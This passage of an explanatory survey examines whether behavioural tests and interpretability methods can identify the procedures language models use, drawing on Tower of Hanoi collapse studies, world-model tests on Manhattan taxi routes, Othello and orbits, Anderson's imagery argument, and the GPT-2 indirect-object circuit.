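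Khan and colleagues objected mainly to the ban on tools. When o4-mini could write and run Python code, it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and switched to another. The older GPT-4o also had Python but gave an invalid solution. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, and that they had wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

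A model that corrects its plan after running a simulation can evidently find and check a method. But a Python interpreter does the long, exact work, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would carry out the method one token at a time.

### The replication

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, it asked for only a few moves at a time so that no answer had to be long, and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. It also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve, so avoiding long answers can't be the whole reason for the shorter chains of thought.

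Dellibarda Varela and colleagues inferred that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output. Their experiment is evidence against an output limit, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a solution split into 50 short pieces contains as many moves that can go wrong as one long answer.

River Crossing gave very different results. On solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded reliably with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but the hardest case was only five pairs with a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves 100 pairs in nearly 200 crossings with hardly any planning. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few solutions and no such routine. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against it can't show where planning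 breaks down.

The objections undermined most of the argument from River Crossing, but not the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. They also undermined part of the finding that supplying an algorithm didn't help. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to find the solution, so its failure to improve doesn't show that it can't carry out a known one. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so the failure to improve on that puzzle needs another explanation.

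### How small errors can make a cliff

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes m moves without a mistake with probability $p^m$. In the Tower of Hanoi, m is 2ⁿ − 1, which gives these chances of a faultless solution:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
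| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 0% | 19% |

The third column falls steeply between eight discs and twelve, even though this imaginary model follows the same procedure with the same reliability per move at every size. The fall occurs because each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this when they interpret their results in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Their central hypothesis is that a model should get worse gradually if it reasons algorithmically and collapse suddenly if it relies on heuristics. But they also give the formula $p^m$ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. So we can't tell from a sudden collapse which kind of model we have, just as we couldn't tell Adder B from Adder C.

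### Testing the constant-error account

The squaring rule can test whether constant errors explain a particular collapse. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, Claude solved slightly under 80% of seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs, in 25 attempts at each size. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate per move predicts a fall to about 64%, or 16 successes. Because Claude solved far fewer than that, it must have become less reliable per move as the puzzle grew.

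The positions of the first mistakes are also evidence against a constant error rate. If half of all attempts have failed by move 50 and the error rate is constant, about 35% should have failed by move 31. But Claude solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The test is less informative for DeepSeek-R1. It solved 18% of eight-disc puzzles and no nine-disc puzzles, but the squaring rule predicts only about 3% success with nine discs, or fewer than one success in 25 attempts.

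A rising error rate might mean that the model switches to a worse procedure on larger puzzles, or that the same procedure becomes noisier. *A model of errors in transformers* favours the second explanation. Its authors, Raju and Netrapalli, argue that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up across a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. Because the errors at different steps are related, the simple formula $p^m$ fits their data badly. Their own formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

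$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)$$

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary one. When q is 2, this becomes $1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, then drops quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, varying only how many of the first moves they asked for. They numbered the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. They also supplied a simple rule for choosing which disc to move, based on the move number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, and the formula fitted the results for all three models.

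This shows that noise could cause a collapse even when a model has a simple rule to follow. It isn't strong evidence that noise does cause it, because the formula has two numbers that the researchers adjust for each model and task, and a version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also doesn't obviously explain Claude's results. With q set to 2, a score of 80% on seven discs would fall to about 33% on eight, which is a steeper drop than the squaring rule predicts but still far from zero. The comparison is rough because Shojaee and colleagues changed the number of discs as well as the number of moves.

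Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it collapsed slightly earlier than before, at eight discs. Random choice was therefore not the main problem. But noise in attention would also affect which token is most probable, and this experiment doesn't remove that noise.

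### Where the mistakes fall

If errors are random slips, they should be spread fairly evenly over steps of the same kind. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* by giving models the best strategy for a puzzle, then asking for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position, so that neither earlier mistakes nor long text could affect the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% at every step with up to 12 discs. In Checker Jumping, with 12 or more checkers of each colour, its error rate was almost zero at most steps but over 50% at a few. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 of each colour.

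Taking the majority of three answers to the same question separates occasional errors from frequent ones. If the model is wrong 8% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time, but if the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. As expected, voting works well in the Tower of Hanoi but can't correct the errors on the hard steps in Checker Jumping.

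Different models had trouble with largely different steps. If those steps were hard for any solver, all the models would have had trouble with them, so the positions of the mistakes may reflect how a particular model works. A total score would hide these positions. But a mistake at a step doesn't show that the model can't do that step. Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, and then combines predictions that started from different positions. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves.

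Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the facts they needed for long tasks, so that only the execution could go wrong. They argue that models become less accurate partly because of self-conditioning, in which mistakes already in the text make further mistakes more likely. This would make errors cluster, contrary to the assumption behind $p^m$. Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, although a slip in the chain of thought might lead to one in the final list of moves. Pushkin and Abbé also found the reverse effect. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight predicted moves right, it stayed accurate for the rest.

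### Newer models

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, most of them newer than the ones Apple tested, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well at every level of River Crossing, while the other models often failed. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro solved higher levels than the rest, but every model failed at the two highest of the six levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level. The best model therefore depended on the puzzle, which is hard to explain by a single general limit on reasoning.

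These results don't isolate reasoning either. "Collapse" in this study includes any answer that the marking program couldn't read or that the model didn't finish within its token budget, which the researchers did not raise for harder levels.

Long chains of dependent steps still caused failures in later models on a different task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 without tools. At depth 15, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus 6 out of 10, but at depth 127 each got only 3 out of 100. If each level of depth is one step, a constant error rate per step that gives 3% accuracy at depth 127 would give 66% at depth 15. That fits Opus's result well but not Sol's, since a model with 66% accuracy would get ten out of ten less than 2% of the time. With tools, 44 of 50 attempts (88%) at a high depth succeeded, compared with about 1% without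 them.

### Changing one stage at a time

Boman proposes a more systematic way to find where a failure arises. He divides the process into seven parts that researchers can in principle observe or change separately: the raw input, the rules for tokenisation, the token history, the model's parameters, its activations, the scores for possible next tokens together with the choice among them, and the text on the screen. Researchers change one part, let the rest of the process run normally, and measure the difference in the error rate:

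$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{error after changing part } j]$$

If a model miscounts letters in 40% of words, but in only 10% after the change, Δ is 0.3.

The four most useful changes are to encode the same input differently, patch or ablate activations, choose the next token by another rule while keeping the scores fixed, and edit the reasoning that the model has written so far. In letter counting, for instance, researchers could insert a correct spelling of the word into the token history, then compare the result with inserting a spelling that contains one error and with inserting irrelevant text of the same length. If only the correct spelling helps, the improvement comes from its content and not from the extra tokens. If a wrong spelling produces a matching wrong count, the model is using the inserted spelling.

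A large Δ doesn't prove that the changed part was at fault. Spelling out a word might fix a problem caused by tokenisation, but it also turns one difficult step into several easy ones, so it could help a model that had no trouble with the tokens. Different changes can also fix the same error, because each part of the process affects the later ones. Boman therefore claims only that a system is sensitive to a particular change. His paper reports no results, though experiments are under way.

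The same approach would improve the Tower of Hanoi experiments. Researchers could take the position where a model first goes wrong and ask it for the next move again, once with the full history and once with only the current position and the rule. If the mistake disappears without the history, the long text probably contributed to it. If the model makes the same mistake in both cases, and on repeated attempts, accumulated noise is an unlikely explanation, and how the model handles that position is worth examining.

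## Can behaviour alone determine a mechanism?

Researchers may want to know both the function a model computes, meaning the output it gives for each possible input, and the procedure that produces those outputs. Even if they have ruled out every outside cause of failure and can test the model as often as they like, its outputs alone cannot show which of two procedures it uses if both compute the same function. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time gives the same answers as one that calculates n(n + 1)/2.

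### Sealed machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied whether an experiment can determine the function a machine computes. He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a state, possibly the same one, and each state shows an output. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it, because some other machine would give the same outputs during the experiment and different ones later.

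Two boxes each have a button and a lamp. One lamp never lights, and the other lights at the hundredth press. After 99 presses, an experimenter with one of the boxes can't tell which it is. More presses don't solve the general problem, because there could always be a box whose lamp first lights at the next press.

A known limit on the number of states changes this. Suppose she knows that the box has at most 100 states. With only one button, a box that returns to an earlier state must repeat the same sequence forever. By the 99th press, the box has either been in all 100 states or started repeating, so if the lamp hasn't lit by then, it never will. (A box whose lamp first lights at the hundredth press needs 101 states.)

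With more buttons, a complete experiment is still possible but may take far too long. A lock that opens only after the right 20-digit code needs just 22 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for a wrong attempt, but finding the code could take 10²⁰ attempts.

The problem is much worse for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. No one can check a model's whole function by testing it, so any claim about the function has to assume something about the untested inputs. Anyone who mistakes Adder D for Adder A has made such an assumption without noticing.

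Even unlimited testing would leave a machine's internal structure uncertain. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example of two machines, one with a single state and one with two. Every state outputs 0 and no input changes either machine's state, so both machines output only zeros whatever the experimenter does. Complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour would reveal only the smallest machine that could produce it, which is unique except for the names of its states.

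### Same state, same future

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s shows how behaviour defines the states of that smallest machine. Call the inputs so far a history. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when no continuation tells them apart:

$$s_1\sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x,\ \ s_1x\in L \Leftrightarrow s_2x\in L$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the histories, $x$ is a continuation and $L$ is the set of valid sequences. Suppose two drivers with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. Any series of turns that is possible for one is possible for the other, so their histories are equivalent.

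Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test of whether a model has a world model, an internal account of the states something can be in and how they change. They used worlds whose rules they knew exactly, such as a street map or a board game. Their task is easier than Moore's because they compare the model with one known machine instead of trying to identify it among all possible machines. Testing still can't prove that the two match everywhere, but it can reveal places where they differ.

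The usual test checks whether a model's next move is legal, which can be far too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. In a smaller version of the game, telling one pair of boards apart takes a sequence of at least four further moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to do so.

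Their two measures therefore use longer continuations. A continuation counts as allowed by the model if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model allows after one history and check whether it also allows them after the other. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero.
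- Distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that should tell the states apart that do so for the model. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as telling them apart that really do.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks. The last two columns of the table show how often a model reached the destination by a valid route, first when it chose every turn and then when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. All figures are percentages.

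| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Noisy shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The model trained on shortest routes succeeded 99% of the time without detours, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of a forced detour. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at that rate about a third of routes should contain at least one detour. The success rate fell by about that much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

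This model hadn't been trained on detours, since a shortest route never contains one. But if it had chosen each turn only from its current corner and its destination, the way it reached the corner wouldn't have mattered. The failure shows that the earlier part of the route did matter, but not why. The model might have stopped representing its location correctly after an unusual turn, or it might have represented its location correctly and still followed patterns that depended on the earlier turns.

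Random slips are another possible explanation, as with Adder C. To test this, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. They then took a set of correct routes, added random errors to as many as the model had got wrong, and reconstructed the map again. This second map was much closer to the real one, so random slips don't explain the model's errors.

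The random-walk model scored only 50% on compression, but it handled detours almost perfectly. A pair of equivalent histories fails if any of 30 continuations exposes a disagreement, so a 2.3% chance of disagreement per continuation would give a score of about 50%. When the researchers compared only the next turn, this model scored 100%. A middling compression score therefore shows that a model doesn't treat equivalent histories exactly alike, but the differences may be too small to affect route-finding.

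The random-walk model was also much larger than the model trained on shortest routes, and it had more training data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million. These differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model trained on noisy routes was as large as the random-walk model and had 31 million routes, but did no better than the shortest-routes model. The variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than model size or the amount of data.

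Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. For 79% of pairs, it accepted at least one statement after one set of clues and rejected it after the other. They tried only five statements per pair, so occasional slips can't easily explain this. If the disagreements were independent, GPT-4 would have to disagree with itself on about 27% of statements to reach 79%.

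### Is the Othello board in the model?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li's research group trained one transformer on lists of moves from championship games and another on lists from artificially generated games, without showing either a board. Both usually predicted legal moves, and probes could read the positions of the discs from their activations. Researchers have often cited such results as evidence that a model can learn a world model just by predicting the next token.

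On the measures that Vafa and colleagues introduced, the model trained on artificial games scored 98% on compression and almost 100% on distinction, while the model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first model still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, but the championship model completed only 5%.

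The probes and the behavioural tests agree for the model trained on artificial games. Their results for the championship model are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the two methods test different things. A successful probe shows that information about the board is present in the model. Compression tests whether the model's predictions depend on anything about the history besides the board. A model can encode the board and also respond to the order of the moves, for instance because strong players tend to follow certain openings. Such a model would pass the probe and fail the compression test. The taxi models also failed the compression test, even though a probe could find the taxi's location over 90% of the time.

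How probes represent the board also affects what they find. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) reports that Neel Nanda's group got different results depending on whether the probe had to identify black and white discs or the discs of the player to move and the opponent. The two descriptions contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. A behavioural test that checks only whether two histories lead to the same board doesn't depend on this choice.

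The 2025 study used such a test to check whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on 100 labelled histories. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to every history that leads to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It was worse than the untrained one at giving different boards different labels.

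The model that had learned Othello may still have learned something about the board. When the researchers trained both models to say which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, so its earlier training evidently helped with a task that depends on the board. The labelling test is more demanding, because it requires a model to generalise from very few examples in a way that matches the board and nothing else.

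Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation. Models were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a state-space model to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training a model to predict legal moves doesn't reward it for distinguishing boards that allow the same moves now, even if they will allow different ones later.

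Moore's machines could not take this shortcut, because a machine that merges two boards into one state can never separate them again. A transformer can take it, because it has all the earlier moves available at each prediction. It may treat two boards alike at move 20 and differently at move 21. Whether the model has the board may therefore have no single answer, because the model can contain enough information to recover the board without ever computing the whole board as a step towards its next move.

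### Predicting orbits without gravity

The same 2025 study contains a clearer case of good predictions without the expected mechanism. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

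$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. Their reasoning was that a model already using Newton's law to predict motion should need little extra training to output the force.

The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For the model's predicted forces in one group of solar systems, the best formula was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. They tried five groups and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. As a check, they gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that predicts the force from the most similar examples. When they ran the search on that method's predictions, it found the right law every time.

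That check shows the formula search works, but it gave the other method an advantage. Newton's formula for the force requires the planet's mass, which the transformer could not infer from the positions because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly affects the other's motion. The formula was still wrong, so missing masses probably don't explain the result.

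A model can fail to apply a law it has learned, though. The researchers gave three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining values were mostly poor. All three can state Newton's law, so this test showed only that they didn't recognise where to use it.

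Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation for the transformer's failure. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model's embeddings and found that it had only partly learned this. In the embeddings, points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly would have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces. But the model did predict positions very accurately, so it might store them in a form that their method can't read.

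When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, transformers learned orbits well. Which procedure they learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With a long history, the models fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. With only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of force. Newton's method needs very little history if the strength of the star's gravity, GM, is known:

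$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)-\frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Liu and colleagues used simplified data, with one planet per system and the same value of GM throughout, so this problem was easier than the original.

On an undisturbed orbit, both procedures give nearly the same prediction, so a model's accuracy there is little evidence of which one it uses. A test in which something knocks the planet onto a new path could still separate them. A model using Newton's method would adjust after two positions, while one fitting an ellipse to the whole history would go wrong because most of its points came from the old path. This test works because the two procedures compute different functions. Behaviour is much less help in choosing between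 procedures that give the same output for every possible input.

### Anderson's argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what happens when people form a mental image. Some thought the mind holds something like a picture, while others thought it holds a description made of abstract statements, such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which view was right.

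He divided a theory into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns it into a response. Suppose that f translates pictures into descriptions, that no two pictures get the same description, and that a computer could carry out the translation in both directions. We can then build a rival theory that uses descriptions:

$$E^*=f\circ E,\qquad T^*=f\circ T\circ f^{-1},\qquad D^*=D\circ f^{-1}$$

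The symbol ∘ means that the process on the right happens first. When the three new processes run in order, each translation cancels the one before it:

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S)))=D(T(E(S)))$$

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus because changes in the process make up for the change in the representation. A test can therefore only support or refute a representation together with the process that uses it.

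Anderson applied this to experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In a theory based on pictures, the mind rotates a grid of dots in small steps, which can explain the extra time. In Anderson's rival theory, the mind stores the letter as a list of lines and angles, including one number for its tilt, and changes that number a little at each step. A greater tilt takes more steps in both theories, so Anderson's theory reproduces the timing as well as the answers.

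Anderson argued that slow rotation is as arbitrary an assumption about a picture as about a description that records tilt as a number. That seems right. Slow change may seem arbitrary for the number, which could be set to zero at once, but a computer can also turn a picture upright in one step. People's slowness shows that something changes gradually, but not whether it is a picture or a number.

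Anderson accepted that behaviour can rule out theories. A theory that predicts the wrong answers is wrong, and so is any rival built to make the same predictions. He also thought that evidence from inside the brain could in principle show whether mental images are represented as pictures or descriptions, though he didn't expect this soon. Researchers can already read a language model's activations, but this internal evidence can also fit more than one mechanism.

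### What the argument leaves out

*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) replied that Anderson's theorem didn't support his conclusions. Among other things, it disputed the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. It argued that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance.

Adders A and B show why the assumption matters. B uses only two columns to work out a carry, so it can't distinguish many sums that A can. No reversible translation can connect the two, because the information in the columns B ignores can't be recovered. Anderson's argument therefore doesn't cover them, and a single sum constructed for the purpose is enough to tell them apart. Most of the failure tests in earlier sections compare mechanisms like these, which ignore different information.

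The argument still applies to two versions of the same mechanism that store the same information in different forms. A machine could store the two columns that B uses as ordinary digits or as positions on dials like those Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, and it could make the same mistakes either way. Failures can therefore show which information a mechanism loses, but not how it stores the rest.

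The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted theories to do more than reproduce a system's answers. He called two systems strongly equivalent if they reach their answers by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Timing can help test this. When n doubles, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about twice as many steps, while one that calculates n(n + 1)/2 still does one addition, one multiplication and one division. If a machine takes twice as long when n doubles, it probably isn't just using the formula.

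Someone could rescue the formula by assuming that the machine pauses longer when n is larger. Anderson's argument relies on the same freedom, since he could assume that each operation in a rival theory took as long as necessary. *Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 1980) calls this the "degrees of freedom" problem. It proposes establishing the system's basic operations independently, before using them to explain a particular result. Pylyshyn called these fixed operations the functional architecture.

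Pylyshyn also proposed that an operation belongs to the fixed architecture only if a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge can't influence it. If the speed at which people seem to rotate mental images changed with what they knew about the object, a theory could not treat that speed as a fixed property of the mind. He argued that many theories of the time failed this test. His approach narrows the choice of algorithm, but it relies on knowledge of the architecture as well as on behaviour.

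### What can replace reaction time?

Researchers know a great deal about a language model's architecture. For example, they know the number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a transformer can perform before it produces a token. That limit alone ruled out one-at-a-time updating in the shuffle-tracking models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied.

Researchers can learn more about how a transformer works from the probabilities it assigns than from the time it takes to produce a token. An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same layers, so a difficult carry when adding numbers takes no longer than an easy one. The probabilities may show that an easy choice was nearly certain and a hard one close to even. But they are still outputs, and a rival procedure could reproduce them too.

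For models that reason before answering, the number of reasoning tokens is the closest equivalent to reaction time. It can show a difference that accuracy does not, as it did with o1's acronyms, but the extra tokens may come from a different procedure or from the same procedure with more checking.

The amount of work each token represents varies, unlike a step in Anderson's theories. One token might complete a calculation while the next fifty repeat it in other words. Developers can train a model to write longer answers, and a user can often get a shorter one by asking, so by Pylyshyn's criterion the number of tokens can't be part of the fixed architecture. We can learn especially little from comparing token totals between models, because their writing habits may differ more than their methods.

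The number of tokens a model writes is more informative when measured across problems of different sizes. Suppose a model has to follow 10, 20 and then 40 swaps in a shuffle. If it writes out every swap, the number of tokens should roughly double each time. If it combines the swaps within its layers, the number might barely change. But a model that has learned to write more on longer problems could also double its tokens without needing the extra ones.

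Researchers can test whether the written steps are necessary by stopping the reasoning early and asking for an answer. If a model depends on writing each swap but has room for only 10, it should do well on problems with 10 swaps and badly on problems with 40. If it still gets the longer problems right, it must be computing much of the answer inside its layers. If it fails, it may have needed the missing steps, or it may just be bad at answering when interrupted. Boman's control, irrelevant text of the same length, would help separate these explanations. Even a clear result would show only how much of the procedure runs through the written text, because different computations within the layers could produce the same text.

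## How reliable are findings from inside the model?

Researchers who look inside a model often propose a circuit, the part of the model that performs a task. Like the hypotheses in earlier sections, a proposed circuit can fit the evidence and still be wrong.

### Who gets the drink?

The best-studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

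The proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced part of a head's contribution with its value from a sentence containing three different names, and checked whether Mary's lead over John changed. This led them to 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do the main work:

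- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred, mainly by passing on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the next group away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

Two more groups, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition in another way. A pair of negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident.

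The last group surprised the researchers. When they ablated all the name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the name movers' function. So even if ablating a part does little damage, that part may have been performing the function before it was ablated.

### Checking the circuit

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits gives the odds between the two tokens:

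$$z_{\text{Mary}}-z_{\text{John}}=\log\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

In the full model this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar sentences with three different names. The average keeps information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. The difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or odds of about 22 to 1, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, which is its faithfulness score. The MLPs kept running, and the model could not do the task without them, so the score tests only the account of the attention heads.

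Faithfulness was a weak test, because a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model and comparing the results. The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the removals that would separate the two most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original lead. Random removals rarely include the combinations that reveal such a gap, just as random sums rarely exposed Adder B.

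### When both names occur twice

The algorithm also predicts a failure when each name occurs twice, because step 2 discards both and the model should have to guess. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that Mary's name also occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

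These results support the idea that the model uses repetition, but a model that guessed would choose John half the time. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts with both names repeated. The model still chose correctly about 89% of the time, so the three steps can't be its whole procedure.

The circuit did even better than the model it is supposed to be part of, because of how the ablation was done. The published circuit keeps the duplicate-detecting heads running only at the second mention of the subject, John. At the second "Mary", the procedure replaces their output with an average, so the circuit gets no signal that Mary is also a duplicate. It has to solve only the original, easy problem, while the full model receives both signals and has to deal with the conflict. The researchers knew which name was the subject when they chose where to keep the heads running,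 so the procedure gave the circuit part of the answer.

### Does a circuit make the model's mistakes?

If a circuit explains how a model chooses an answer, it should also produce the model's wrong answers. An average score can easily hide a failure to do this. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts and found only 884 errors. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

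Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the prompts it got wrong. They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods, using averages as replacements. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and corrected the rest. Its accuracy works out at 99.4%, compared with 99.1% for the model, so it again outscored the model, this time on ordinary prompts. It got 96% on a version of the usual faithfulness score.

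One possible reason is that errors are too rare to influence the search for a circuit, but that can't be the whole reason. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the examples used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In another IOI experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in the search. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

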